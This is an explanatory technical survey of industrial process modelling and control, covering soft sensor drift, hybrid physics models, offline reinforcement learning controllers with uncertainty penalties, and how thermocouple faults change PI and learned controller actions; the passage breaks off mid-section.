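A soft sensor degrades when it loses accuracy as the process changes around it, which can happen within minutes if the plant switches operating mode. Takeuchi, Nishino and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-supervised Approach to Soft Sensor Modeling for Fault Detection in Industrial Systems*, estimated refrigerant leaks in air-conditioning systems that switch between heating and cooling. With a separate model for each mode, the estimate jumped at every switch, even though switching modes does not change the amount of refrigerant lost. Requiring the two models to agree at the switch reduced the average jump by 81% on one unit and 72% on another, but slightly worsened the fit to laboratory data. The smoother estimates are more plausible, but the team could not check them because it had no measurements of the actual leaks in those units.

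Degradation over months is harder to attribute to one cause. In *From Drift to Adaptation to the Failed ML Model*, Ashraf, Ansar and colleagues (2026) predicted the pressure drop across an air preheater at a 660 MW coal-fired power station. Their neural network had a test R² of 0.98 on data from January. Between 7 and 10 April it met the team's criterion for failure, a daily error above twice the test error three times in a row. The plant's operating pattern had changed and the logging interval had shortened from ten minutes to eight, and either could have contributed. Retraining on recent data reduced the error to between 1.0 and 1.8 times its original level, depending on the method. Such retraining can also make a network less accurate under older conditions, which is a problem if they return.

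*GVFs in the Real World* (Janjua, Shah and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of changing conditions, from a Canadian drinking-water plant that records 480 sensor values every second. The plant switches between production mode, when pumps draw water through a membrane filter, and backwash mode, when water runs backwards to clean the filter. The range of valid sensor readings changes with the mode. The river water also changes, from clear under winter ice to murky with meltwater in spring. Many of the causes, such as weather upstream or farm runoff, are not measured by any sensor at the plant, so their effects appear in the model's data as changes in the relation between its inputs and outputs.

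The team trained a neural network to predict a weighted sum of a sensor's future readings, with most of the weight on the next 100 time steps. Its inputs were 185 sensor values, a running average of each, and a code for the plant's operating mode, which the team considered key to good predictions. After training on four days of data, a network with its fitted numbers frozen predicted the fifth day well. The team then trained on data from November and tested on the first week of December. Predictions of incoming water temperature and filter pressure both started far from the correct values. A network that adjusted itself after every new reading corrected this error, but the frozen one did not.

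That comparison covers two sensors, and Janjua and colleagues present it only as graphs. They also replayed stored data instead of running live, and lengthened the time step from one second to ten, which made the forecast harder. The graphs make clear that updating is needed, but not how large the seasonal effect is.

### Adapting a model in service

Continual updating suits the water plant because each new reading soon shows whether the last prediction was right. For a soft sensor that estimates composition, the laboratory result needed for that check may take hours. To predict wafer measurements, Choi and colleagues keep a main model fixed and attach two small correctors. One adjusts the influence of inputs that have shifted, and the other removes recent errors specific to a piece of equipment. On later production data held back for testing, this reduced errors by an average of 6.1% on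 one dataset and 10.1% on the other, compared with the best competing method on each. However, the test supplied the true value after every wafer, while factories typically measure only a sample of them.

*Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (Zong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes ROAM, a method that uses written records to adjust a soft sensor's predictions while laboratory results are pending. ROAM leaves the soft sensor unchanged and adds a correction to its output. The correction has five components: a fixed offset, a change of scale, a hidden change in load, a change in how fast the process responds, and a change in how the model's internal state relates to the output. At the start of each operating period, a large language model reads shift logs and maintenance records and gives a direction, strength and confidence for each component. ROAM then revises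 these estimates as measurements arrive.

In a simplified case with one component, suppose the language model uses the logs to propose raising the estimate by 4 units, with a variance of 4. The first laboratory sample shows that the soft sensor was 10 units too low, and the variance of the sample's error is 12. The sample gets a weight of 4/(4 + 12), or a quarter, so the correction rises from 4 to 5.5. If the language model had been less confident, with a variance of 12, the weight would be a half and the correction would rise to 7. ROAM then shrinks the correction if it is still uncertain or unlike those derived from the training data.

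The team tested ROAM on scenarios based on a mineral thickener in Nanjing and on a simulated penicillin fermentation. For the thickener, they trained the soft sensors on normal operation only. An XGBoost model had an R² of 0.99998 on a held-back normal run. Under hidden shifts, such as a failure in chemical dosing that barely shows in the inputs, its R² was 0.17. ROAM raised that to 0.34. With a small recurrent neural network, the error under hidden shifts was as follows, on the paper's scale:

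| Method | Error under hidden shifts |
|---|---|
| Unchanged soft sensor | 22.96 |
| Retraining the last layer | 22.57 |
| Retraining the whole network | 22.90 |
| ROAM | 18.33 |

The language model contributed little to this improvement, since ROAM still reached 18.47 when a neutral first guess replaced it. Most of the gain came from delayed measurements and process signals. Removing the safeguards that shrink corrections lowered the error under hidden shifts to 5.3, but raised the error under shifts visible in the inputs from 0.55 to 0.73. Removing them seems worthwhile in these scenarios, but a plant's next shift may be different. In the fermentation, ROAM reduced errors during process faults by 7% to 25%, depending on the underlying model.

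### What physics adds

The straight line fails at 370 K because it has the wrong shape. If an engineer instead assumes that the rate grows exponentially with temperature, the same two points at 340 K and 350 K give the correct value of 8. A physics-based model can extrapolate this way because its equations hold beyond the data used to calibrate it.

Hybrid models combine physical equations with a fitted part. Lawrence and colleagues distinguish serial and parallel designs. In a typical serial design, a fitted model estimates an unknown term in the physical equations, such as the reaction rate in a heat balance. In a parallel design, the fitted model adds a correction to the physical model's output.

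The physics helps only if it covers the part that has to extrapolate. A serial model with a perfect heat balance still underestimates heat release by half at 370 K if its reaction rate comes from the straight line. Suppose instead that the physical part of a parallel model wrongly assumes that the rate doubles every 12.5 K. Alone, it predicts 5.3 at 370 K. A linear correction fitted between 340 K and 350 K raises that to 6.1, better than the straight line's 4 but still 24% too low. Lawrence and colleagues warn that a parallel hybrid may do no better than its physical part when conditions differ drastically from those in training, and that a serial hybrid cannot be expected to compensate for physical equations with the wrong structure. If a second heat-releasing reaction starts at 365 K and the equations omit it, even the exponential law underestimates heat release above that temperature.

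Adding physics to a data-driven model improved predictions outside the training conditions more in one experiment than in another. In *Hybrid Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Data-Efficient Polymerization Modeling with Incomplete Kinetics* (2026), a hybrid of this kind, trained on as few as ten data points, continued to follow a polymerization reaction after the training period ended, and did so better than two purely data-driven models. Its predictions were checked against a physics-based simulation, which favours a model containing some of the same physics. *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (2025) compared models with measured temperatures and found less benefit. Its hybrid sometimes beat a plain neural network outside the training range, but still became less accurate there. The purely physical model was about equally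 poor inside and outside the range.

Since the benefit varies so much, engineers need to measure how quickly a particular model's error grows outside its training range. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks as Fast Surrogate Models for Electrochemical Flow Reactors* (2026) does this by raising one input at a time above its training maximum, in steps set as a percentage of the training range, and recording the error at each step. For the stirred reactor, the reference values above 365 K would have to come from a detailed simulation, because the protective system shuts off the feed at that temperature.

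## What happens when the controller picks actions its records do not contain?

A soft sensor that extrapolates badly gives wrong estimates only when the plant reaches unfamiliar conditions, but a controller that uses a model to choose its actions can take the plant there. It compares many possible actions and picks the one with the best predicted result, so if the model greatly overrates an untried action, the controller will try it. The problem is most serious in offline reinforcement learning, which never tests its predictions on the plant during training.

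### How a program learns a policy from records

The program first divides the historian's data into time steps. Each step consists of the reactor's state, the old controller's action and the state that followed. Engineers define a reward, for example up to 10 points for every step spent close to 350 K. The program then calculates each step's return, which is the total reward from that step onwards, with a factor $\gamma$ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

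$$G_k = r_k + \gamma r_{k+1} + \gamma^2 r_{k+2} + \dots$$

Suppose the old controller opened the coolant valve to 48%, and the rewards from then until the end of the record were 2, 5 and 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the return is 2 + 4.5 + 8.1, or 14.6.

Next, the program fits a critic that predicts the return from the state and the action. In operation, the controller uses the critic to score many possible valve openings given the latest readings, and applies the one with the highest score. The recorded returns depend on what the old controllers did afterwards, so a score estimates the return from taking one new action and then going back to the old controllers. A controller that chooses this way at every step can still beat every recorded run by combining the best parts of several.

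Many methods look further ahead. Instead of the recorded return, they train the critic towards the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $Q$ is the critic's score, $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is any action available there. This can reveal better sequences of actions than any in the records. But part of each target is now the critic's own prediction, often for an action that the records don't contain.

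### Why the highest score is too high

Suppose several valve openings are each worth 10, and the critic scores each one either 2 too high or 2 too low, independently and with equal probability. Each score is right on average, but the highest one tends to be too high. With two openings, both scores are too low only a quarter of the time, so the highest averages 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 8, or 11. With three openings it averages 11.5, and with ten, almost 12.

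Choosing the valve opening with the highest critic score does no harm while all the openings are equally good. It becomes harmful when the critic's errors are larger for unfamiliar actions. Suppose a 45% opening is common in the records and worth 10, and the critic scores it 1 too high or 1 too low. A fully open valve never occurs in the records and is worth only 4, and the critic is equally likely to score it 8 too high or 8 too low. Half the time, the fully open valve scores 12, while the 45% opening never scores above 11. The controller then opens the valve fully and gets 4, which lowers its overall average from 10 to 7.

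Bloor and colleagues explain that ordinary reinforcement learning can correct such errors by collecting new data. The program would open the valve fully, receive 4 and lower the score. Offline learning cannot make this correction, and methods that train the critic on its own highest scores magnify the error. If the highest score at each step is 1.5 too high, the first round of training adds 0.9 × 1.5, or 1.35, to the targets. The next round starts from those inflated scores, and after many rounds the error settles at 13.5. Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025) note in *HOFLON* that the usual techniques for stabilising reinforcement learning reduce this overestimation only slightly.

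### A simulated reactor start-up

HOFLON is a method designed for start-ups and changes of product. It trains its critic on recorded returns, so the critic never learns from its own scores. The controller still has to pick the action with the highest score, so HOFLON subtracts a penalty for unfamiliarity to keep that choice near the records. An autoencoder, a type of neural network, learns to compress each recorded combination of state and action into four numbers and then reconstruct it. It tends to reconstruct unfamiliar combinations less accurately, so HOFLON uses the reconstruction error as the penalty. A further small penalty discourages abrupt moves. In simulated start-ups of a polymer reactor, HOFLON earned an average total reward of 13,044, compared with 10,135 for the recorded runs.

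In November 2026, Chan, Evripidou and colleagues at Imperial College London reported how much of this success depended on the familiarity penalty, and tested a replacement, in *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*. They used the same simulated reactor, which starts at 350 K without initiator, the chemical that sets off the reaction. Every half hour for 100 hours, the controller sets the initiator feed and the coolant temperature. It has to bring the polymer concentration to 100 kg/m³ while holding the reactor at 350 K.

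The records consist of 100 simulated start-ups under PI controllers with randomly chosen gains. In all of them, the coolant stayed between 340.1 K and 344.4 K. The learned controller could set the coolant anywhere from 280 K to 400 K, so the records cover less than 4% of its range.

The replacement critic is a Gaussian process, a model that gives each prediction together with a measure of its uncertainty. For each state and action it supplies a predicted return $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which is generally small near recorded combinations and larger away from them. The controller picks the action with the highest value of

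$$\mu - \kappa\sigma$$

minus the same small penalty for abrupt moves. The number $\kappa$ sets the degree of caution. In the valve example, the fully open valve scored 12 with a standard deviation of 8, so $\kappa = 1$ reduces its score to 4. The familiar opening scored 9 or 11 with a standard deviation of 1, so it drops only to 8 or 10 and wins.

Chan and colleagues trained five critics of each type and ran each with three sequences of measurement noise, for 15 runs per controller. They counted a run as failed if its total reward was below 6,000.

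| Critic | Penalty for unfamiliar actions | Failed runs | Median total reward | Highest temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | None | 4 of 15 | 13,020 | 375 K |
| Decision trees | Familiarity penalty (original HOFLON) | 0 of 15 | 13,393 | 364 K |
| Gaussian process | None ($\kappa = 0$) | 13 of 15 | −261,594 | 568 K |
| Gaussian process | $\kappa = 3$ | 0 of 15 | 13,464 | 356 K |
| None (recorded PI runs) | None | 4 of 100 | 11,017 | 360 K |

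In the 13 failed runs without a penalty, the controller raised the coolant to 400 K, the highest value available, typically after about 10 hours. The reactor then ran away to more than 550 K. Far from its data, this Gaussian process predicts the average return of all the records, so an untried action scores higher than the familiar ones whenever they fall below that average. The standard deviation of its predictions is about 481 for such actions, compared with a typical 4.3 on recorded runs held back from the fitting. With $\kappa = 3$, the penalty subtracts about 1,440 from the score of a completely unfamiliar action and about 13 from that of a familiar one.

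The original familiarity penalty was far smaller. At one recorded state, the tree critic's scores varied by 247 across the possible actions, while the penalty varied by only 0.024. Yet without the penalty, 4 of 15 runs overshot the polymer target and reached between 367 K and 375 K. Chan and colleagues point out that decision trees give the same score to ranges of actions, so even a tiny penalty can determine which of those actions is chosen. Three of the four failures came from a single critic, so the failure rate is a rough figure.

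The same familiarity penalty made results worse when the team added it to a second version of the Gaussian process. All 15 runs without the penalty failed, but none exceeded 360 K, whereas all 15 runs with it ended in thermal runaway. The controller had reached states where the critic gave every action nearly the same score, so the reconstruction error determined which action it chose, even though the autoencoder had no data for those states either.

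The two versions of the Gaussian process differ mainly in their kernel, the formula for how quickly a record's influence fades with distance. They had almost the same R² on held-back runs (0.978 and 0.979). In use, the first version had no failures in 60 runs with $\kappa$ between 0.5 and 3. The second failed in 12 of 15 runs at $\kappa = 0.25$, and it spent most of its time outside the range of the records until $\kappa$ reached 3. At $\kappa = 3$, it still settled 2 K above the temperature setpoint. The held-back runs could not reveal this difference because they contain only the old controllers' actions. The kernel may not fully explain the difference, since the team also fitted the two versions differently.

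### An input that changed with the controller

The original HOFLON critic also received the accumulated error, the running total used to calculate a PI controller's integral term. The PI controllers in the records stopped adding to this total whenever a feed or coolant setting reached its limit, a standard precaution against overcorrecting later. They were at a limit during start-up, so the total did not change in the records, but it kept growing under the learned controller.

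If the polymer concentration is 80 kg/m³ below target for five hours, the running total grows by 400 under the learned controller but does not grow in the records. The reactor's physical state could be the same in both cases, but the critic receives an input far outside its training data. This training-data bias comes from the old controller's software, so studying the reactor's chemistry would not reveal it.

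Chan and colleagues left the running total out of their new critic, so the controller has no integral term to remove a persistent error. With $\kappa = 3$, it typically settled 0.20 K from the temperature setpoint, compared with 0.04 K for the original method.

### What the penalty guarantees

If the Gaussian process estimates its uncertainty accurately, the true expected return of any single action chosen in advance exceeds $\mu - 3\sigma$ with 99.87% probability. But the controller compares several hundred actions and picks the one with the highest score. As with the valve openings, this favours actions whose scores happen to be too high, so the 99.87% probability doesn't apply to the chosen action or to a whole run.

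Chan and colleagues also derive a limit on how far the new controller could fall short of old practice. Leaving out the penalty for abrupt moves, the loss in expected return is at most

$$\frac{2\kappa\,\bar\sigma}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is the average uncertainty about the old controllers' actions, in the states that the new controller reaches. With $\kappa = 3$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and an uncertainty of 4.3, the limit is 258. Holding the reactor exactly at its setpoints earns a return of about 500, so even in familiar states the limit is loose. At an uncertainty of 481 it is almost 29,000, which is no protection at all. The derivation also assumes that the uncertainty estimates hold in every state along the way, and the team offers it as a reason for the method's design, not as a guarantee.

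Every run in the experiment used the same simulated reactor and starting state, and only the measurement noise changed. The team did not test the controller with a disturbance or a different reaction rate. It also chose $\kappa = 3$ using the same three noise sequences as in the reported results. The new controller differs from the original in its critic, its penalty and its inputs, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one change. The comparison between $\kappa = 0$ and $\kappa = 3$ is much cleaner because only the penalty differs, but 15 runs are too few to establish a low failure rate.

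### Imitation and pessimism

A more cautious approach is to copy the old controllers. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to reproduce the recorded action in each state and ignores the rewards. Implicit Q-learning also learns only from recorded actions, but gives more weight to those that turned out well. Suppose three recorded actions in the same state had returns of 4, 6 and 14. Implicit Q-learning fits a value for the state, and in a typical setting it penalises a value that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high. The fitted value is then 12.4, compared with an average return of 8, and it can never exceed the best recorded return. The policy then learns to copy the recorded actions, with most weight on those with returns above the fitted value.

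Conservative Q-learning changes the critic instead. Bloor and colleagues describe it as adding a term to the training that lowers the critic's scores for actions outside the records and raises them for recorded actions. The aim would be to lower the fully open valve's score from 12 to below the familiar opening's 9 or 11. The method needs no separate estimate of uncertainty, but engineers have to choose how strong to make the extra term.

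Controllers that are cautious in this way do not reliably outperform conventional ones. *SMPL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared a dozen offline methods with expert-tuned conventional controllers or optimisers on four simulated plants. The table gives the average reward for the conventional baseline and three of the offline methods. Advantage-weighted actor-critic, like implicit Q-learning, gives more weight to recorded actions that did well. Deep deterministic policy gradient is a standard method with no protection against unfamiliar actions.

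| Method | Stirred reactor | Atropine | Penicillin | Antibodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional baseline | −0.19 | −20.6 | 3.31 | 1,323 |
| Advantage-weighted actor-critic | −0.10 | −8.4 | 2.33 | 1,374 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −2.53 | −13.9 | 2.55 | 1,255 |
| Deep deterministic policy gradient | −1.32 | −203.1 | −1.97 | 711 |

The unprotected method did worst on three of the four plants. Conservative Q-learning beat the baseline only on atropine, and no method beat the baseline on penicillin. On the stirred reactor, conservative Q-learning scored below the unprotected method. A failed run there carries a 1,000-point penalty, so a few failures can change the ranking.

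### Correcting a proposed action

Another remedy leaves the learned policy unchanged and adjusts each action before it reaches the plant. In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) train a separate model to predict the sum of the temperature and concentration errors. In any given state, the predicted total error is a convex function of the action. A convex curve is shaped like a bowl, so adjusting the action to reduce the predicted error cannot end in a false minimum.

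Suppose a policy outputs a 40% valve opening and the model's predicted cost is $(a-60)^2/100$, where $a$ is the opening in per cent. The slope at 40% is −0.4. With a step size of 25, the correction adds 10 percentage points, so the valve opens to 50%.

The team tested this on a simulated polymer reactor with three tasks: start-up, a change from 350 K to 355 K with less polymer, and the reverse change. They scaled the scores so that the worst recorded PI run gets 0 and the best gets 100.

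| Controller | Start-up | Change to 355 K | Change to 350 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded PI runs (average) | 39 | 53 | 41 |
| Behaviour cloning | 41 | 73 | 5 |
| Behaviour cloning, corrected | 66 | 81 | 67 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 99 | 89 | 88 |
| Implicit Q-learning, corrected | 97 | 90 | 89 |

The correction greatly improved the weak policy but barely changed the strong one's average. At start-up, however, it raised the strong policy's worst run from 73 to 81. The convex model predicted less accurately than an ordinary neural network, with an R² of 0.73 against 0.99, but its corrections controlled the reactor better. The ordinary network seems to have predicted cost mainly from the state and responded only weakly to the action, which a correction depends on.

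In the correction that Durkin and colleagues call a safety layer, convexity guarantees only that the model's cost has no false minima, so the action with the lowest predicted cost may still be unsafe. The model learned from the same records as the policy, and its cost measures distance from the setpoints, not from a dangerous temperature.

### Cooling trials in two buildings

Google DeepMind's trials with the equipment maker Trane provide stronger evidence because they ran on real equipment for three months at each site. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller for the chilled-water plants of a university and of a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The controller used ten neural networks with the same structure but different random starting values. Where the records contain little data, the networks'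 predictions tend to differ, and the controller uses the standard deviation of those predictions to measure uncertainty.

Every five minutes, the controller generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied fixed limits on its actions. For each combination, the networks predicted energy use and 24 other quantities that had to stay within bounds, such as water temperatures. The controller added one standard deviation to a prediction before comparing it with an upper limit. For example, if the water must stay below 7 °C, a prediction of 6.8 °C with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C passes, but a prediction of 6.6 °C with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C fails because the sum is 7.1 °C. Among the remaining combinations, the controller usually picked the one with the lowest predicted energy use plus one standard deviation.

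The learned controller and Trane's rule-based one ran on alternate days. Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads, and found that the learned controller saved about 9% of energy at one site and 13% at the other. It stayed within the bounds about as often as the rule-based one. The team had no time to run the system without the uncertainty penalty, so the trials do not show how much the penalty contributed. The learning was also not purely offline, because the team retrained the networks every day on the latest data, and 5% of the time the controller deliberately explored, treating uncertainty as a bonus instead of a penalty.

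The old records were poor training data because the rule-based controller had kept many settings the same throughout. The networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and the load and to ignore the actions, yet their prediction errors were still low. The team discovered the fault by changing one setting at a time, such as a chiller's temperature setpoint by half a degree Fahrenheit, and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. The team improved the networks by giving each prediction fewer, carefully chosen inputs. It also trained them only on data from the learned controller's operation, although the rule-based controller had produced about ten times as much.

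Disagreement between networks would probably not have exposed this fault. If none of the ten uses a setting in its predictions, they all predict the same effect for it, so the uncertainty penalty stays small where the controller has the least data.

### DeepThermal and other plant uses

Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) report that their system, *DeepThermal*, recommended fuel, air and water settings to improve combustion in four Chinese coal-fired power stations. They trained a simulator on one to two years of records, then trained a policy on a mixture of recorded and simulated steps.

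Two filters limited the policy's reliance on the simulator. The program discarded a simulated step if small changes to its inputs caused large changes in the simulator's prediction. It kept steps that passed this test, but divided the reward for unfamiliar ones by a number that grew with their difference from the records, so a reward of 10 might become 5. This allows the policy to go somewhat beyond the records where the simulator seems reliable.

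Operators applied the recommendations by hand, in tests that mostly lasted between 1 and 1.5 hours. In six reported tests at two of the stations, combustion efficiency peaked at 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points above its starting value. Zhan and colleagues estimate that a half-point improvement saves a 600 MW unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year. But these gains are peaks from short tests, with no parallel period of ordinary operation for comparison. The tests show that operators could follow the advice in a working station, but they provide little evidence of how the policy would perform over a year or on its own.

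Other plant controllers have been trained first on records and then kept learning while running the process. Bloor and colleagues describe a controller for the acidity of open algae ponds that first imitated a PID controller and then adjusted itself daily. Another project trained a temperature controller for an industrial distillation column on historical data before refining it in operation. Continued learning gives these controllers corrections that offline learning lacks, but the plant has to tolerate some mistakes.

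### The cost of caution

A controller that stays close to old records repeats the behaviour in them. In the polymer experiments with action correction, many of the recorded PI controllers were slow to restore the polymer concentration after the change to 350 K. Behaviour cloning copied that slowness and scored 5, far below the records' average of 41.

Implicit Q-learning can avoid the old controllers' worst actions, but it still depends on what they tried. In the original HOFLON tests, it earned only 4% more than the average recorded start-up, while HOFLON, which could depart slightly from the records, earned 29% more. The gap probably depends heavily on how engineers build the controller, since in the action-correction experiments implicit Q-learning came close to the best recorded start-up.

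Caution reduced reward very little in the Imperial College simulation. Raising $\kappa$ from 0.5 to 3 cut the share of start-up steps outside the range of the records from 42% to 7.5%, and the median reward at $\kappa = 3$ was less than 0.5% below the best at any setting. Those records already contained good start-ups to combine. If every old controller had been slow, a strong penalty would have kept the new one slow too, and running it would have added little data that could justify a change. The cooling trials avoided this problem through deliberate exploration, which is easier to accept in an office building than in a reactor that can run away.

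A penalty for unfamiliar actions also does not help when the plant or a sensor has changed since the data were recorded. In a Gaussian process, $\sigma$ depends on how close the current inputs are to the recorded ones, not on whether the recorded outcomes still hold. If a new catalyst doubles the reaction rate, or a thermocouple starts to read 3 K low, a reading near 350 K is still close to the recorded ones, so $\sigma$ stays small and the controller acts with no extra caution.

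## How does a damaged temperature sensor change the controller's action?

A controller acts on the sensor's reading, so the effect of damage depends on the rule that turns readings into valve movements. An engineer can work out that effect by hand for a PI controller. A learned policy is harder to predict, because two policies with the same test score can respond very differently to the same fault.

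### Types of sensor fault

In this table, $x$ is the true temperature of the reactor's liquid and $o$ is the thermocouple's reading.

| Fault | Reading | Example with the liquid at 350 K |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | $o = x + b$, with $b$ constant | Always 347 K |
| Drift | $o = x + ct$, with the error growing over time $t$ | 349 K after a month, 348 K after two |
| Frozen value | The same number whatever $x$ does | 345 K, and still 345 K if the liquid warms |
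| Spike | One brief, large error | 400 K for one second |
| Added noise | $o = x$ plus an error that changes at random | Anywhere from 348 K to 352 K |
| Dropout | No reading | Blank |

Most of these faults result from how a thermocouple is built. Two wires of different alloys meet at the hot end, and the temperature difference between that end and the cold end produces a voltage (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026, *Data-Driven Remaining Useful Life Prediction for Pt–Rh Thermocouples*). Standard conversion tables assume a cold end at 0 °C, so the electronics must correct for its actual temperature. If the cold end warms from 25 °C to 35 °C and the correction stays at 25 °C, the thermocouple reads about 10 K low. *Design and measurement methods for a lithium vapor box similarity experiment* (2018) lists this correction among the error sources in its temperature reader, along with noise and the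 amplifier's gain and offset.

According to *Modified Thermocouple Sensor and External Reference Junction Enhance Accuracy*, uneven wires can also generate an extra voltage that appears as an offset, and impure metals cause a gain error, which grows with the temperature difference between the two ends. Stray voltages from nearby equipment have a similar effect. *Direct current thermo-mechanical testing* (2026) cites a study in which type K thermocouples, a common nickel-alloy design, read 36 °C to 51 °C low when an electric current heated metal above about 1000 °C.

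Thermocouples drift because their alloys slowly change. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Cold-Working Deformation on the Measurement Accuracy and Stability*, attribute the drift to atoms rearranging at 350 °C, and mainly to oxidation at 700 °C. Their type K thermocouples drifted by only 0.2 K to 0.4 K in 720 hours at 350 °C. In earlier tests that they cite, the drift was 10 K to 50 K after 1,500 hours at 1100 °C to 1150 °C. Rough handling during assembly can matter more than age. After the team squeezed one cable to reduce its cross-section by 38%, it read nearly 3 K low at 500 °C before any ageing.

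The stirred reactor runs at only 77 °C, where such changes should be much slower. Corrosion may be a bigger concern in other chemical reactors. *Overcoming high-temperature performance limitations* reports that type K thermocouples lose accuracy or fail after about two years at 400 °C in gases containing sulphur or chlorine.

A reading can freeze when the electronics or the network keep repeating an old value. A broken wire can also freeze it, because many instruments then send the reading to one end of its range. *An Intelligent Logic-Based Mold Breakout Prediction System Algorithm* describes a steel-casting system in which failed thermocouples always show either 300 °C or 0 °C, depending on their position. Loose connections can cause spikes, noise or dropouts.

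### Filling in a missing reading

A policy usually needs a number for every input, so software has to supply one when a reading is missing. The policy then acts on that number as if it were a measurement.

Suppose the thermocouple drops out at 350 K while the liquid is warming by 1 K per minute, so that the liquid is at 360 K ten minutes later. Filling the gap with the last reading still gives 350 K, and so does filling it with the average of the plant's records. Engineers often scale a network's inputs by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, and the effect of filling the gap with zero depends on whether it happens before or after this scaling. A zero inserted after scaling means the average, 350 K. If the standard deviation is 1 K, a reading of 0 °C (273 K) inserted before scaling becomes −77, far beyond anything in the training data.

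Blank inputs can do more damage than slightly old ones. Jiang (2026), in *Median Temporal Ensembling*, simulated a robot arm that received blank camera frames, like those from a driver that fills gaps with zeros. The blank frames cut the arm's success rate from 100% to 51%, whereas briefly freezing the picture lowered it by at most 8 percentage points. In other systems, zero is an ordinary reading, so a false zero is harder to notice. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019) simulated traffic lights in which a failed sensor indicated an empty queue, and controllers trained without sensor failures became very unreliable.

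Chasalow, Wu and Murphy (2025), in *Missing Data Multiple Imputation for Tabular Q-Learning in Online RL*, describe the weaknesses of several methods for filling in missing data. Replacing each missing reading with its last known value can create a combination that could never occur, such as a temperature from before a shutdown with a feed flow from after it. Repeating the last complete set of readings avoids this but discards sound current readings.

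A model can instead estimate the missing value from the other readings and the previous state. But during a long gap, each estimate builds on the one before. If the model underestimates the warming by 0.2 K per minute, its estimate is 2 K too low after ten minutes. Chasalow and colleagues therefore run several randomly varied estimates in parallel, so that their spread reflects the uncertainty.

Gaps in temperature data are hardest to fill when they depend on the missing values themselves. For example, if a loose connection opens only when the reactor is hot, all the missing readings are high, so the average of the remaining readings will always be too low.

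### What a PI controller does

The reactor's PI controller sets the coolant valve's opening, in per cent, to

$$u = 40 + 4\left(e + \frac{1}{10}\int e\,dt\right)$$

where $e$ is the reading minus 350 K and time is in minutes. The integral term stops changing only when $e$ is zero. If the thermocouple reads 20 K low, $e = x - 20 - 350$, which is zero when the liquid is at 370 K. The controller therefore holds the reactor at 370 K, if the cooling system can cope with a reaction running about four times as fast. In practice, the safety instrumented system should shut off the feed at 365 K, provided its own thermocouple is sound.

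If the 20 K offset appears suddenly, the proportional term alone subtracts 80 percentage points and the valve shuts at once. If the error instead grows by 1 K per month, the controller keeps the reading close to 350 K while the liquid warms to 370 K over twenty months. The historian's temperature record then appears to show good control throughout.

The offset would have a smaller effect without the integral term. In a simplified plant where each percentage point of valve opening cools the liquid by 0.5 K, a purely proportional controller with the same gain would settle at about 363 K. The integral term removes any lasting difference between the reading and the setpoint, so the liquid's temperature ends up off by the sensor's full error.

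A frozen reading is more dangerous because nothing the controller does can change it. Suppose the reading sticks at 345 K, 5 K below the setpoint. The valve's opening is then

$$u = 40 + 4\left(-5 - \frac{5t}{10}\right) = 20 - 2t$$

The valve opening drops from 40% to 20% immediately, then shrinks by 2 percentage points per minute. After ten minutes the valve is fully shut, and it stays shut however hot the liquid becomes.

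Repairing the sensor may not restore cooling immediately. If the integral term has kept accumulating for an hour, it contributes −120 points. If the repaired thermocouple then reads 360 K, the formula gives 40 + 40 − 120, or −40%, so the valve stays shut, an effect called integral windup. A controller that stops accumulating when the valve reaches its limit would have an integral term of only −20 points and open the valve to 60% as soon as the reading returned. This precaution speeds up recovery but does not prevent the faulty reading from shutting the valve.

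If the reading freezes at exactly 350 K, the valve stops moving. The loop appears to be working, but the controller would not respond if the reactor began to overheat.

Spikes and noise matter less here. A one-second spike of 50 K makes the controller command a fully open valve, but most industrial valves can't move far in a second, and the spike adds only about 0.3 points to the integral term. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 K makes the commanded opening vary with a standard deviation of about 2 points, which mainly wears out the valve.

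### When a small error reverses the action

The PI controller changes the valve's opening in proportion to the error, but a learned controller that picks the highest-scoring action can switch to the opposite action.

Suppose the reactor's jacket can carry either coolant or steam, and a critic scores the two actions as follows, where $d$ is the reading minus 350 K:

$$Q_{\text{cool}} = 10 + d, \qquad Q_{\text{heat}} = 10 - d$$

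When the liquid is at 352 K and the thermocouple is accurate, cooling scores 12 and heating scores 8. If the thermocouple reads 3 K low, it shows 349 K. Heating then scores 11 and cooling 9, so the controller heats a reactor that is already too warm. The same fault would make a PI controller's proportional term open the coolant valve to 36% instead of 48%, which would still cool the reactor, but not enough.

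With a constant offset, the learned controller eventually switches back to cooling, because the reading passes 350 K once the liquid passes 353 K. If the reading is frozen at 349 K, the controller heats continuously from the first minute. With an error of only −1 K, the PI controller would take 90 minutes to shut its coolant valve.

In *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2021) cool a simulated building with a controller that also picks the highest-scoring action. Each of the four zones has two possible airflow levels, which makes 16 combinations, and one neural network scores all of them from the temperatures and the weather. A false reading in one zone can therefore change the airflow in another. Someone tampering with a sensor or its network connection could also feed the controller false readings.

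### Two sensors that always agreed

Backup sensors do not necessarily make a learned policy safer, since it may not use them as an engineer would. Suppose a reactor has two thermocouples that gave identical readings throughout training. A model infers the temperature as

$$\hat x = w_1 o_1 + w_2 o_2$$

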